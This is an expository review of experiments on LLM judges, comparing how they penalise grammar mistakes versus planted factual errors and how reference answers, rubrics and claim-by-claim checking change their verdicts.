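Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured reactions to style and substance in the same seven judges. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or the level of formality. Others changed the claim itself, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a statement about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim stronger or broader. The study reports two probabilities:

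S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter

R = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should matter

An ideal judge would score 1 on both S and R. The seven judges averaged 0.945 on S and 0.319 on R, so they missed about two thirds of the changes in what a claim said. The high S doesn't prove that newer judges ignore tone, because the researchers converted the judges' graded scores into verdicts using cut-offs chosen to keep S at 0.90 or above. R is the informative number, because it shows how few real changes the judges registered once the cut-offs were strict enough to screen out harmless ones. The edits were also milder than a jeering rewrite, and overstating a claim is not the same as getting a fact wrong.

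The same paper points out that whether an edit should matter depends on what the judge is grading. A change of tone matters when grading tone but not when grading scientific accuracy. An edit's size doesn't determine whether it should matter, since changing two words can make a claim false, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it true. By that standard, GPT-4o mini was right to react to the sarcasm, because its instructions covered tone, and the small size of the planted error doesn't justify such a weak reaction to a false statement. The instructions didn't specify how large the two penalties should be, which depends on how much the person using the judge cares about tone and accuracy.

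## Does the judge miss the false statement, or notice it and give it little weight?

Judges do both. In a second experiment, Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 about accuracy alone, and it ranked ungrammatical answers well above answers with several major factual errors, the reverse of its overall ranking. So it could recognize many of the false answers but gave accuracy too little weight when judging overall. In later tests with smaller falsehoods, judges usually didn't mention the error. Showing the judge a correct answer prevents many of these misses, while stricter instructions have helped less.

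### Accuracy, helpfulness and language as separate questions

In Wu and Aji's Multi-Elo Rating System, the judge compares the same answers as before, but on one quality at a time, and each quality gets its own Elo ratings. The qualities are accuracy (factual correctness and logical consistency), helpfulness (relevance and depth) and language (clarity, coherence, grammar, syntax and tone). The idea comes from machine translation, where graders often score a translation's fluency separately from its faithfulness to the original.

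These are GPT-4's ratings when it received a separate prompt for each quality, next to its overall ratings from the first experiment. Both sets come from the 2023 version of GPT-4, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with a newer one.

| Kind of answer (about 100 words) | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1200 | 1384 | 1415 | 1482 |
| Misspelt | 1139 | 1196 | 1051 | 1213 |
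| One minor factual error | 1120 | 1378 | 1334 | 1415 |
| Ungrammatical | 1018 | 908 | 560 | 771 |
| Several minor factual errors | 993 | 1248 | 1200 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 794 | 926 | 995 | 861 |

GPT-4 rated the ungrammatical answers 224 points higher on accuracy than those with major factual errors. With that gap, the ungrammatical answers would be expected to take 78% of the points, compared with 37% in the overall verdicts. The same reversal appears in the 50-word answers, where the accuracy ratings were 908 for faulty grammar and 746 for major factual errors.

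The two kinds of answer scored almost the same on helpfulness. The false answers did better overall because they led by 435 points on language.

A rough calculation suggests how much weight GPT-4 gave each quality. The simple average of the three ratings is 905 for answers with major factual errors and 829 for ungrammatical ones. The false answers' 76-point lead is close to their overall lead of 90, so GPT-4 ranked the two kinds about as one would expect from a judge that gave good language as much weight as truth.

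The same ratings show how heavily accuracy would have to count to put the ungrammatical answers first. Call its weight w, and let helpfulness and language share the rest equally. The false answers lead by an average of 226.5 points on those two qualities, so the ungrammatical answers come out ahead if

224w > 226.5(1 − w)

which means that w must be just over one half. Elo ratings are not grades, and averaging them is only an approximation. Still, a judge could treat accuracy as the most important of the three qualities, at 45% of the total, say, and still prefer the false answers.

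The experiment shows that GPT-4 knew enough to put most of these answers in a sensible order when asked only about accuracy. Its overall ranking must therefore have come from looking less carefully, from giving the errors too little weight, or from both. The reversal doesn't prove that GPT-4 had noticed every false statement when it gave its overall verdicts, because a prompt about accuracy may make the judge look harder for errors.

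### The halo effect

Grammar affected GPT-4's accuracy ratings even when each quality had a separate prompt. The ungrammatical answers contained no planted falsehoods, yet their accuracy rating was 182 points below that of the sound answers, almost half the 406-point drop for major factual errors.

GPT-4 also gave lower language ratings to answers with major factual errors, though these answers were meant to be fluent. It rated their language 420 points below that of the sound answers, about half the 855-point drop for faulty grammar, and slightly below that of the misspelt answers (995 against 1051).

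This looks like a halo effect, similar to the one Hosking and colleagues saw in crowd workers, who marked irrelevant answers as less factual.

Part of the effect may be justified, though. Bad grammar can change what a sentence claims or make it contradict itself, and the accuracy prompt covered logical consistency. The language prompt covered coherence and tone, so an answer that recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress may fairly lose points on both.

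Too few ties may also have exaggerated the effect. When two answers are equally accurate, the right verdict is a tie, but GPT-4 rarely called ties in the first experiment. If it called them just as rarely here, it may have picked the better-written answer in such cases. A weak preference for better writing could then produce a large gap in the ratings without GPT-4 judging the ungrammatical answer to be false.

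The same habit could explain why answers with one minor factual error got a higher accuracy rating than ungrammatical ones (1120 versus 1018). If GPT-4 missed the error, the two answers would have seemed equally accurate, and it would have chosen the better-written one.

Length affected the accuracy rating less than the overall rating. Cutting a sound answer from 100 words to 50 lowered its accuracy rating by 42 points and its overall rating by 386. But the same cut lowered the accuracy rating of misspelt answers by 88 points and of ungrammatical ones by 110, even though it added no planted falsehoods. Perhaps the spelling and grammar mistakes stood out more in a shorter text.

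### One prompt or three

Wu and Aji also tried a version in which a single prompt asked GPT-4 to grade all three qualities independently. This table shows the accuracy ratings from both versions and from people.

| Kind of answer (about 100 words) | GPT-4, separate prompts | GPT-4, combined prompt | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1200 | 1284 | 1180 | 1056 |
| Misspelt | 1139 | 1178 | 1121 | 1028 |
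| One minor factual error | 1120 | 1221 | 1090 | 1026 |
| Ungrammatical | 1018 | 911 | 1076 | 1015 |
| Several minor factual errors | 993 | 1054 | 1044 | 1036 |
| Several major factual errors | 794 | 805 | 963 | 1030 |

With the combined prompt, the accuracy rating of ungrammatical answers fell from 1018 to 911. The gap between them and the sound answers doubled, from 182 points to 373, while the gap for answers with major factual errors grew only from 406 to 479. GPT-4 now rated ungrammatical answers as less accurate than those with several minor factual errors, and misspelt answers as less accurate than those with one such error, so the asymmetry between language and facts had partly returned within the accuracy rating.

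Wu and Aji suggest that the qualities influence one another when the judge grades them together, regardless of its instructions. The language ratings hardly changed between the two versions, so language seems to have influenced accuracy more than the reverse. Separate prompts avoid some of this, but they take three times as many calls to the model, and the user has to decide how much each quality should count.

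### What people did with the same questions

Asking the crowd workers to rate accuracy separately hardly helped. They rated answers with major factual errors only 26 points below sound answers for accuracy, compared with 66 points below in their overall verdicts. They also rated the answers with major factual errors 15 points above the ungrammatical ones for accuracy, though a gap that small could easily be chance.

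Experts did better, ranking answers with major factual errors last for accuracy among the full-length answers. These answers were rated 113 points below those with faulty grammar, which gives the ungrammatical answers an expected score of 66% against them. With samples as small as those in the experts' first round, that gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. The gap in the experts' overall ratings was wider, at 216 points, so asking about accuracy separately did not visibly improve their judgment.

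People seem to have graded all three qualities on one screen, so GPT-4's combined prompt is the fairer comparison. With that prompt, GPT-4 was about as good as the experts at ranking true but ungrammatical answers first on accuracy, with an expected share of 65% against the experts' 66%.

The experts and GPT-4 differed far more over language. Faulty grammar lowered the language rating by 117 points when the experts judged and by 855 when GPT-4 did. Wu and Aji conclude that people may be less sensitive to language errors. If GPT-4 gave the three qualities similar weight in its overall verdict, its larger penalty for faulty grammar would explain much of the difference between its overall ranking and the experts'.

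### False statements that judges never mention

The major factual errors that Wu and Aji planted were often absurd, and smaller falsehoods are much harder to detect. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, planted false information in Korean answers and checked whether a judge mentioned it in its written feedback. They ignored the scores because it was unclear how many points a judge should deduct for each error. Their test therefore isolates whether a judge notices an error from how much weight the judge gives it.

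The researchers started with 106 answers that people had scored above 4 out of 5. They dropped 18 that were unsuitable, such as invented stories, and an annotator altered a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph in each of the remaining 88. Three reviewers then checked the altered passages, and the researchers kept the 54 answers whose errors all three recognized. The reviewers knew where to look, so they had an easier task than the judges.

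| Size of the change | Answers | Named by GPT-4o | Named by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 54 | 9 (17%) | 9 (17%) |

GPT-4o named one of the 34 word-level errors, and Claude named none. Similar misses may explain why GPT-4o mini reacted so weakly to a single changed fact in Feuer and colleagues' experiment.

The judges did better when they saw the altered answer beside the original. GPT-4o chose the original in 36 of the 54 pairs and Claude in 37, where guessing would give 27. GPT-4o named the actual error in 26 pairs and Claude in 32, about three times as often as when they saw only one answer. The error was the only difference between the two answers, and Son and colleagues point out that judges rarely get such a pair in practice.

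The judges sometimes made the correct choice for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o invented reasons for its preference in 13 pairs, and Claude did so in 16. GPT-4o also chose the original at least ten times without naming the planted error, so its number of correct choices overstates how often it identified the error.

One reward model chose the original in 23 of the 54 pairs and another in 21, no better than guessing. Both picked the better answer about 90% of the time in the researchers' ordinary pairs, where the answers differed in general quality.

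Son and colleagues found that judges were also lenient towards language errors, often failing to penalize Korean answers that slipped into characters or sentences from another language. This result is closer to the weak reaction to misspellings in Doddapaneni and colleagues' test than to GPT-4's severity towards broken English.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 2024 models, and a judge may know less about Korean topics than about English ones. No rerun with newer judges seems to exist, though *Beyond Consensus (2025)* suggests that newer models still have the problem. In that study, 14 models judged feedback that language models had written about 366 faulty programs. They typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

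At those rates, a judge's approval is only weak evidence that feedback is valid. Suppose half of the feedback is valid. The judge approves 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid feedback, so 56% of the approved feedback is valid (0.96 / (0.96 + 0.75)), compared with 50% of all feedback.

Judges are similarly lenient when they give scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most answers look good when a judge sees them alone.

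### Reference answers

Doddapaneni and colleagues found in 2024 that a reference answer reduced GPT-4 Turbo's misses, and most later work agrees. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to give credit for incorrect answers. Adding a reference answer changed up to 85% of their correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, and generally brought the judges closer to human graders.

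Judges seem to miss false statements because they lack the knowledge to recognize them. *No Free Labels* (2025) tests how reference answers affect judges, using questions and answers written by finance professionals. Without a correct reference, the judges agreed well with experts only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. References written by experts largely removed this problem.

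A judge can also miss an error because it lacks the document needed to detect it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information, although one of them gave a range of prices per square foot. A judge given only the reply found no error in three runs, but flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

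Three judges checked claims from a public collection that labels each claim as supported or unsupported by a source. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565–0.587 without the source and 0.775–0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, the worst judge with the source scored well above the best judge without it.

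However, a reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. Kumar and colleagues found that it helped on questions with a single right answer but not on news summaries. On the summaries, a judge with a correct reference summary scored 0.552, about the same as a judge with neither the summary nor the article (0.565). Giving a judge the article improved its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. Many different summaries of one article can be correct, so a judge may mistake a harmless difference from the reference for an error.

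The same risk applies to advice on stress or time management, where good advice can take many forms. A reference therefore helps most with questions about dates, names and mechanisms, and less with the open-ended questions in Wu and Aji's experiment.

References can also make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions with official answers, people and an LLM judge graded the same answers from GPT-4o.

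| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge accepted only about 3% of the answers that people called incorrect (0.9 / 28.0), but rejected 15% of those they called correct (10.8 / 72.0). It sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required. This is almost the opposite of *Beyond Consensus*, where the judges accepted nearly everything.

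Newer judges may need references less on some tasks. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models support language teaching, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 with human graders on 48 tasks. Prompts with a reference answer did as well as plain prompts or slightly better, while prompts that combined a reference with step-by-step reasoning did worse than plain ones. With only 48 tasks, small differences between prompts may be due to chance. The best combination, DeepSeek V3.2 with a reference, matched the human verdict 91.1% of the time. The three models are the most recent named judges in the tests of reference answers covered here, and both developers have since released newer models.

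### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge can see a reference answer and still rely on its own memory. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with false ones and telling judges to grade by the reference. For a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might name another person or, less plausibly, Paris.

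Each judge graded two answers against each reference, one that matched it and one that did not. A judge that followed the instructions would accept the matching answer and reject the other, even if the reference was false. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on a set of real Google queries.

| Judge | True reference | False reference, same type of thing | False reference, different type |
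|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 59.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.5% | 69.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 98.7% | 91.5% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 77.2% |

The true-reference column comes from the tests in which the mismatched answer named the same type of thing. It shows that all four judges catch nearly every such answer when the reference is true and the error concerns the central fact.

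When the reference was false, the judges often rejected answers that clearly matched it. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, so GPT-4o, which scored 40%, must also have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement agreed with what the judge already believed. The judges could therefore compare an answer with a reference, but they gave their own knowledge more weight than the reference.

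Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges and report that larger models are not reliably better. GPT-5's results don't fit that description well. Across four sets of questions, its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points when the replacement was of the same type, while GPT-4o's fell by 27 to 49. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B also did much better than the ordinary one. The problem seems to be much smaller in judges that reason before answering.

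Whether a judge is wrong to overrule a reference depends on which of them is right. Rejecting a false reference may protect the user from an error in the answer key. But facts change after a model's training ends, and a judge that relies on its training data instead of an updated reference will mark new, correct answers as wrong.

### How closely scores follow the number of errors

Even a judge that notices errors and has a reference may not deduct points in proportion. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, researchers at EURECOM, a French research centre, tested this on 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer from Wikipedia. They used five levels of falsehood. The lowest was a faithful paraphrase of the Wikipedia answer, and each higher level kept the earlier errors and added new ones.

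In the example about American Independence Day, the first altered version moves the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The next version changes the year to 1781. By the last version, the holiday is an "unofficial event" and the colonies have freed themselves from Spanish rule.

Six open models then scored all 500 answers from 1 to 5, with the reference answer and a rubric in the prompt. The researchers compared them with methods that check an answer claim by claim. One of these, RAGAS, uses a language model to split the answer and the reference into short claims and to check which ones support each other. It then computes

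P = supported claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

R = reference claims that the answer covers / all claims in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the answer and the reference each contain ten claims and eight match, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. In a variant of this method, a language model only splits the text into claims, and a small model trained to recognize whether one statement follows from another checks them.

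The next table shows the correlation between the scores and the level of falsehood. A perfect method would have a correlation of −1, since scores should fall as errors increase.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| LLM judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| LLM judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
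| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claim by claim (variant) | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claim by claim (variant) | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claim by claim (RAGAS) | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Kendall's correlation measures only whether the scores put the answers in the right order. If no scores are tied, a correlation of −0.86 means that 93% of pairs are in the right order, and −0.95 means 97.5%.

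Every claim-by-claim method did better than every judge. The choice of model can't be the whole reason, because Llama 3.3 70B appears in both groups. Part of the advantage may come from the scale, since a proportion of claims can reflect small differences that a whole-number score from 1 to 5 can't. The judges are fairly small models, and the experiments date from 2025, so the results don't show how well a leading model of 2026 would do as a judge.

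Checking claims individually largely removes the problem of how much weight to give a false statement, because the score depends only on how many claims match. Bad grammar can lower the score only if it makes a claim hard to extract or check. But every claim counts equally, so a wrong date for a minor event lowers the score as much as a dangerous recommendation.

### Stricter instructions

There is only weak evidence that telling a judge to be stricter helps if it gives false statements too little weight. In Doddapaneni and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo missed more flaws when it had a rubric. Lee and colleagues found that judges still overruled the reference when given detailed instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several verdicts from the same judge did not prevent this either.

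Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of four pieces of information in the prompt. Showing the judge the source accounted for all of the improvement in detection, raising the share of real errors found by 32 percentage points. Stating the requirements for an answer mainly reduced false alarms, by 3.59 per error-free answer. In a related test, numbering the source's sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88. Clearer instructions therefore reduced false alarms, but only the source gave the judge the knowledge to find more errors.

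A company's own researchers produced these results, and they wrote down numerical predictions before running the tests. Only 32 of the 81 they tested came true, so the measured effects deserve more trust than the theory behind them.

Changing the rubric can still help identify verdicts that need a second look. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) estimate, without knowing the right answer, the risk that a panel of judges is wrong. They look for signs of disagreement within the panel and, where they have the data, check whether the verdict shifts when they make the rubric stricter, ask for evidence first or swap the order of the answers. On HaluEval, which tests whether judges recognize made-up information, the majority of a six-judge panel was wrong in 19.4% of cases. In the half of cases with the lowest estimated risk, it was wrong in 7.9%, so a person could concentrate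 on checking the other half.

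## What can these experiments isolate, and what can they not?

A planted-error experiment can isolate how a judge reacts to a known flaw if nothing else in the answer changes. It can also compare two judges that grade the same flawed answers. None of the experiments covered here shows how many grammar mistakes a judge treats as equal to one false statement, because nobody has planted both kinds of error, in varying numbers, in otherwise identical answers. Experiments on judges alone also cannot settle how much grammar should count.

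### What planting an error adds

A researcher who only observes a judge may find that it tends to reject answers with false statements. But a weak model that gets facts wrong may also write shorter or vaguer answers, and the judge may have rejected them for that. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, dealt with this problem in tests of programs that score how faithful a news summary is to its article. They paid crowd workers to change summaries as little as possible while adding one error, which produced 889 pairs. In one pair, "homegrown players" became "foreign players". The two versions have the same length and style, so if a program scores the second one lower, the changed word must be the reason. (An LLM judge can give the same text different grades on different runs, so it needs repeated trials as well.)

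The original text doesn't have to be perfect, because any mistake it already contains is in both of the versions being compared. Doddapaneni and colleagues therefore checked only a random quarter of their original answers by hand. But existing mistakes can still affect the comparison. If an original answer wrongly gives 1887 for 1987, an edit meant to make the date wrong could correct it. A judge may also react differently to an answer's first error than to its fifth, and Ma and colleagues warn that their pairs can't show what happens when a summary is already full of errors.

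### Answers written from scratch

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write each flawed answer from scratch, so the answers differ in more than their errors. The table compares the five answers about stress printed in their paper. The counts are approximate because a garbled phrase can count as one mistake or two.

| Answer about stress | Words | Pieces of advice | Language errors | Language errors per 100 words |
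|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 43 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor factual errors | 49 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Major factual errors | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced learner ("misspelt") | 48 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Intermediate learner ("ungrammatical") | 45 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

The ungrammatical answer gives the most advice of the five. In this answer, GPT-4 imitated a learner by leaving out the reasons, without otherwise simplifying its ideas. The advanced learner's answer explains that deep breaths calm the nerves, while the intermediate learner's answer only lists advice. A judge told to consider the level of detail could reward the length of the list or penalize the lack of explanation. Such differences may cancel out across 40 questions, but nobody has counted them.

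The two learner answers have nearly the same density of mistakes, but GPT-4 rated ungrammatical answers 442 points below misspelt ones. If these examples are typical, the number of mistakes explains little of that gap and their seriousness must explain more.

The printed answers are evidently from the 50-word set. Wu and Aji changed only the length in the instructions for that set, so an intermediate learner had to make at least five mistakes in 50 words instead of 100, which doubled the minimum density of mistakes. A short ungrammatical answer may therefore score below a long one both because it is shorter and because its mistakes are denser.

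Some of the planted language errors damage an answer's claims, which they were supposed to leave intact. The short answer about conflict at work contains the sentence "One can also differing emotions to minimize encounters", whose meaning is unclear. It comes from the advanced learner, who was meant to make only a few minor mistakes. GPT-4 credited the answer with advice on "managing emotions", but a less generous judge could find no advice in the sentence and penalize the answer for missing content.

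The sarcastic answers in Feuer and colleagues' experiment also lost some content in the rewriting. As a partial control, the same model, GPT-4o mini, rewrote the answers in a bland style, which lowered their scores by only 8%. Rewriting alone therefore can't explain much of the 96% drop for sarcasm. The control doesn't show whether the lost details mattered, because the bland answers kept nearly all of them.

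### Facts that are hard to check

Failing to flag a statement counts as a judge's mistake only if the statement is clearly false. Many of Wu and Aji's questions ask for advice, and the advice in the flawed answers isn't always clearly bad. The answer with minor errors recommends running a marathon and sleeping for ten hours. A judge that doesn't flag this advice may have missed an error, or it may have rated the advice as acceptable. Drinking ten cups of coffee a day is more clearly bad advice. The professional John Zen is invented, but a judge would have to establish that no such person exists.

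Questions with documented answers avoid this problem but have others. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, one altered answer dates the Declaration of Independence to 5 August but still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and says that Congress voted "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could spot the error without knowing any history, because the dates contradict each other. In another case, about who breaks a tie in the US Senate, the alterations left the main point true. The researchers don't know how common such cases are.

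An edit meant to change a fact can also break the grammar. One of the crowd workers who edited summaries for Ma and colleagues changed "St Louis was hit Tuesday by flash floods" to "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods". The researchers classed this as a factual error, but the most obvious fault is the missing "was". If a program scores the edited sentence lower, the cause may be either the changed fact or the broken grammar.

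### One model as writer and judge

Wu and Aji, Doddapaneni and colleagues, and Feuer and colleagues each used a judge that had also written at least some of the flaws. Such a judge may favour its own style, and the overlap also limits which errors enter the test. Wu and Aji made GPT-4 list each factual error with an explanation, so it could plant only statements it could recognize as false. The test therefore contains few of the mistakes that a model makes without knowing it, which are the ones it's likely to miss as a judge.

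Human-written errors may also be harder to find than a machine's. Ma and colleagues measured how well the programs separated faithful summaries from unfaithful ones using ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 50%. The programs mostly scored 50% to 70% on the human-written errors. On a similar collection of mistakes that summarization models had made on their own, most scored 70% to 84%. These programs predate today's LLM judges, and the two collections differ in other ways, but the result is a reason to include human-written errors.

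### The pool and the margins of error

An Elo rating sums up a competitor's results against everyone in the pool. If the judge's preferences don't fit a single scale, the rating depends on who else is in it. Suppose that a judge picks an ungrammatical answer in 10% of comparisons with fluent answers and in 50% of comparisons with other answers in bad English. In Wu and Aji's pool, a full-length ungrammatical answer meets eight fluent kinds of answer and three with language errors, so it would win about 21% of its comparisons:

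(8 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.50) / 11 ≈ 0.21

Against four fluent opponents and seven in bad English, it would win about 35% of the time. Its rating would rise by more than 100 points, although the judge's verdict on each pair would be the same. These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. Feuer and colleagues point out that preferences between texts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Of the design choices they varied in their test, the baseline answers and the wording of the judge's instructions changed the ranking of models most.

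Wu and Aji publish no margins of error. The 40 questions set a limit on how precise the result can be, however often one reuses the answers. Suppose the judge compared only the ungrammatical answers with those containing major factual errors, and gave the same verdict in both orders. An expected share of 63% would then have a standard error of

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 40) ≈ 0.076

so the 95% range would run from about 48% to 78%, which includes an even split. The published ratings also draw on comparisons with ten other kinds of answer, which should narrow the range, but the tables don't show by how much. Resampling the questions would show it. One draws 40 questions at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the ratings, and does this many times to see how far they move.

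### How many grammar mistakes equal one false statement?

The most serious obstacle to comparing grammar with facts is the dose, meaning how many errors each answer contains and how bad they are. A simple model shows why. Let P be the chance that answer A beats answer B. The odds of A winning are P / (1 − P), and the model assumes that each error in an answer lowers its log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by a fixed amount:

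ln(P / (1 − P)) = (f × F_B + g × G_B) − (f × F_A + g × G_A)

An answer contains F false statements and G grammar slips, with a penalty of f for each false statement and g for each slip. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses a model of this form to study language models' preferences among names and numbers, with a coefficient for each feature, such as starting with a vowel.

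Take an invented judge with f = 0.8 and g = 0.2. Each false statement counts four times as much as a slip. Answer A is fluent but has 3 false statements, for a total penalty of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Answer B is true but has 15 slips, for a total of 15 × 0.2 = 3.0. The difference is 0.6 in A's favour, so

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)) ≈ 0.65

The false answer wins about 65% of the time, close to the 63% that GPT-4's ratings predict when an answer with major factual errors faces one with faulty grammar. Yet it would be wrong to say that this judge gives more weight to grammar than to truth. The next table shows how its verdict depends on the number of grammar errors in the true answer.

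| Slips in the true answer | Total penalty for slips | Chance that the answer with 3 false statements wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 12 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 15 | 3.0 | 65% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 83% |

By choosing the number of slips, the experimenter can make the same judge look strict about facts or careless about them.

A ranking only sets a limit on how heavily a judge weighs a false statement relative to a grammar error. If an answer with 3 false statements ranks above one with 15 grammar errors, the 3 false statements together must count less than the 15 grammar errors, so each false statement counts less than five times as much as a grammar error. A judge could count a false statement four times as much, or count the two equally, and still produce this ranking.

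### The exchange rate in the 2023 ratings

The distances between the ratings are more informative than their order. GPT-4 rated answers with several major factual errors 621 points below sound ones. Wu and Aji estimate that those answers had about three such errors each, which makes about 207 points per error. GPT-4 rated the ungrammatical answers 711 points below sound ones, but nobody has published how many grammatical errors they contained. The table shows, for several possible counts, how many grammatical errors would lower a rating as much as one major factual error.

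| Slips in each ungrammatical answer | Slips equal to one major false statement, GPT-4 | Slips equal to one major false statement, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Even if each answer contained only five grammar mistakes, the minimum in GPT-4's instructions, the model implies that both judges deducted more for a major false statement than for a single grammar mistake. If the full-length answers had as many grammar mistakes per word as the printed example, they contained about 20 each, and a false statement counted five or six times as much as a grammar mistake. The 2023 ranking is therefore compatible with judges that treated each false statement as worse than a grammar mistake.

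The unknown number of slips doesn't affect a comparison between judges, because everyone graded the same answers. The ratio of the factual penalty to the grammar penalty was 5 for the experts and 0.87 for GPT-4, so the experts' ratio was 5.7 times GPT-4's. That figure is unreliable because the experts' ratings are too imprecise: the margin of error on their 54-point grammar penalty is larger than the penalty. A larger sample of experts would solve this problem, but collecting more verdicts would not reveal how many slips the answers contained.

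The same model may also reconcile the 2023 ratings with the milder results of the pairwise test by Doddapaneni and colleagues. In that test, the sound answer's share was 57% against grammar errors and 78% against false statements, which corresponds to penalties of 0.28 and 1.27 in log-odds. Three false statements would then carry a total penalty of 3.8 and 15 grammar errors about 4.2, so the answer with false statements should win about 61% of the time, again close to the 63% from the 2023 ratings. The match is partly luck, since the judges, questions and instructions were different, and some of the altered answers may have had more than one grammar error. Still, it shows that both studies' results could be consistent with the same penalty per error.

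### When errors don't simply add up

All this assumes that every error of one kind carries the same penalty. Wu and Aji planted one minor factual error in some answers and about three in others, which allows a rough check. If the penalties add up, the penalty for three errors should be three times the penalty for one.

| Judge and length | Cost of one minor error | Cost of about three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
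| GPT-4, 100 words | 67 | 276 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4, 50 words | 108 | 245 | 2.3 |
| Claude, 100 words | 55 | 138 | 2.5 |
| Claude, 50 words | 55 | 161 | 2.9 |

The ratios average almost exactly 3 but vary a good deal, and without margins of error it isn't clear whether the variation is real.

Language errors may well behave differently. In Walsh and Ivan's typo test, the GPT-5 grader's scores barely changed until about a third of the characters were corrupted, and then they collapsed. An exchange rate measured below such a threshold would be useless above it. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), which compares how people and language models weigh separate criteria in reviews of research papers, gives another reason for caution. For people, a paper's presentation score had a nearly linear effect on the overall judgment. For GPT the effect may have been curved, but its scores covered too narrow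 a range to be certain.

The same study found that GPT's judgments were only about a quarter as noisy as people's. Noise moves every win rate closer to 50%, which shrinks all the penalties. This is another reason to compare people and models by the ratio of their penalties.

Errors can also interact. Bad grammar might draw a judge's attention away from a false statement, or it might make the judge more likely to check the facts. None of the main experiments can detect either effect, since none planted false statements and grammar mistakes in the same answer.

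### How much should grammar count?

Even if we knew exactly how many grammar errors a judge treats as equal to one factual error, we wouldn't know whether that weighting is right. Wu and Aji argue that factual accuracy is more important than some other qualities, but they acknowledge that there is no consensus on which should come first. They note that a detailed explanation of black holes may be accurate and still useless to an eight-year-old, while a draft email with a wrong detail may still be worth having.

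The studies don't share a standard either. Doddapaneni and colleagues kept an altered answer as flawed only if their reviewers thought it deserved a lower score. Some of these answers contained just a single misspelling, so a judge that ignores it fails their test. Wu and Aji criticize judges for penalizing bad language too heavily. These positions are compatible, since a misspelling could deserve a small penalty and a falsehood a large one, but neither group specifies how large each penalty should be.

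Feuer and colleagues distinguish a judge's explicit biases, which come from its instructions, from its implicit ones, which it already has. They argue that a judge can't choose between two answers without some bias and that as much of it as possible should be explicit. They expected a judge with no instructions about priorities to weight their five criteria equally. But equal weighting is also a value judgment, because it would make correctness a fifth of the grade, the same as conciseness.

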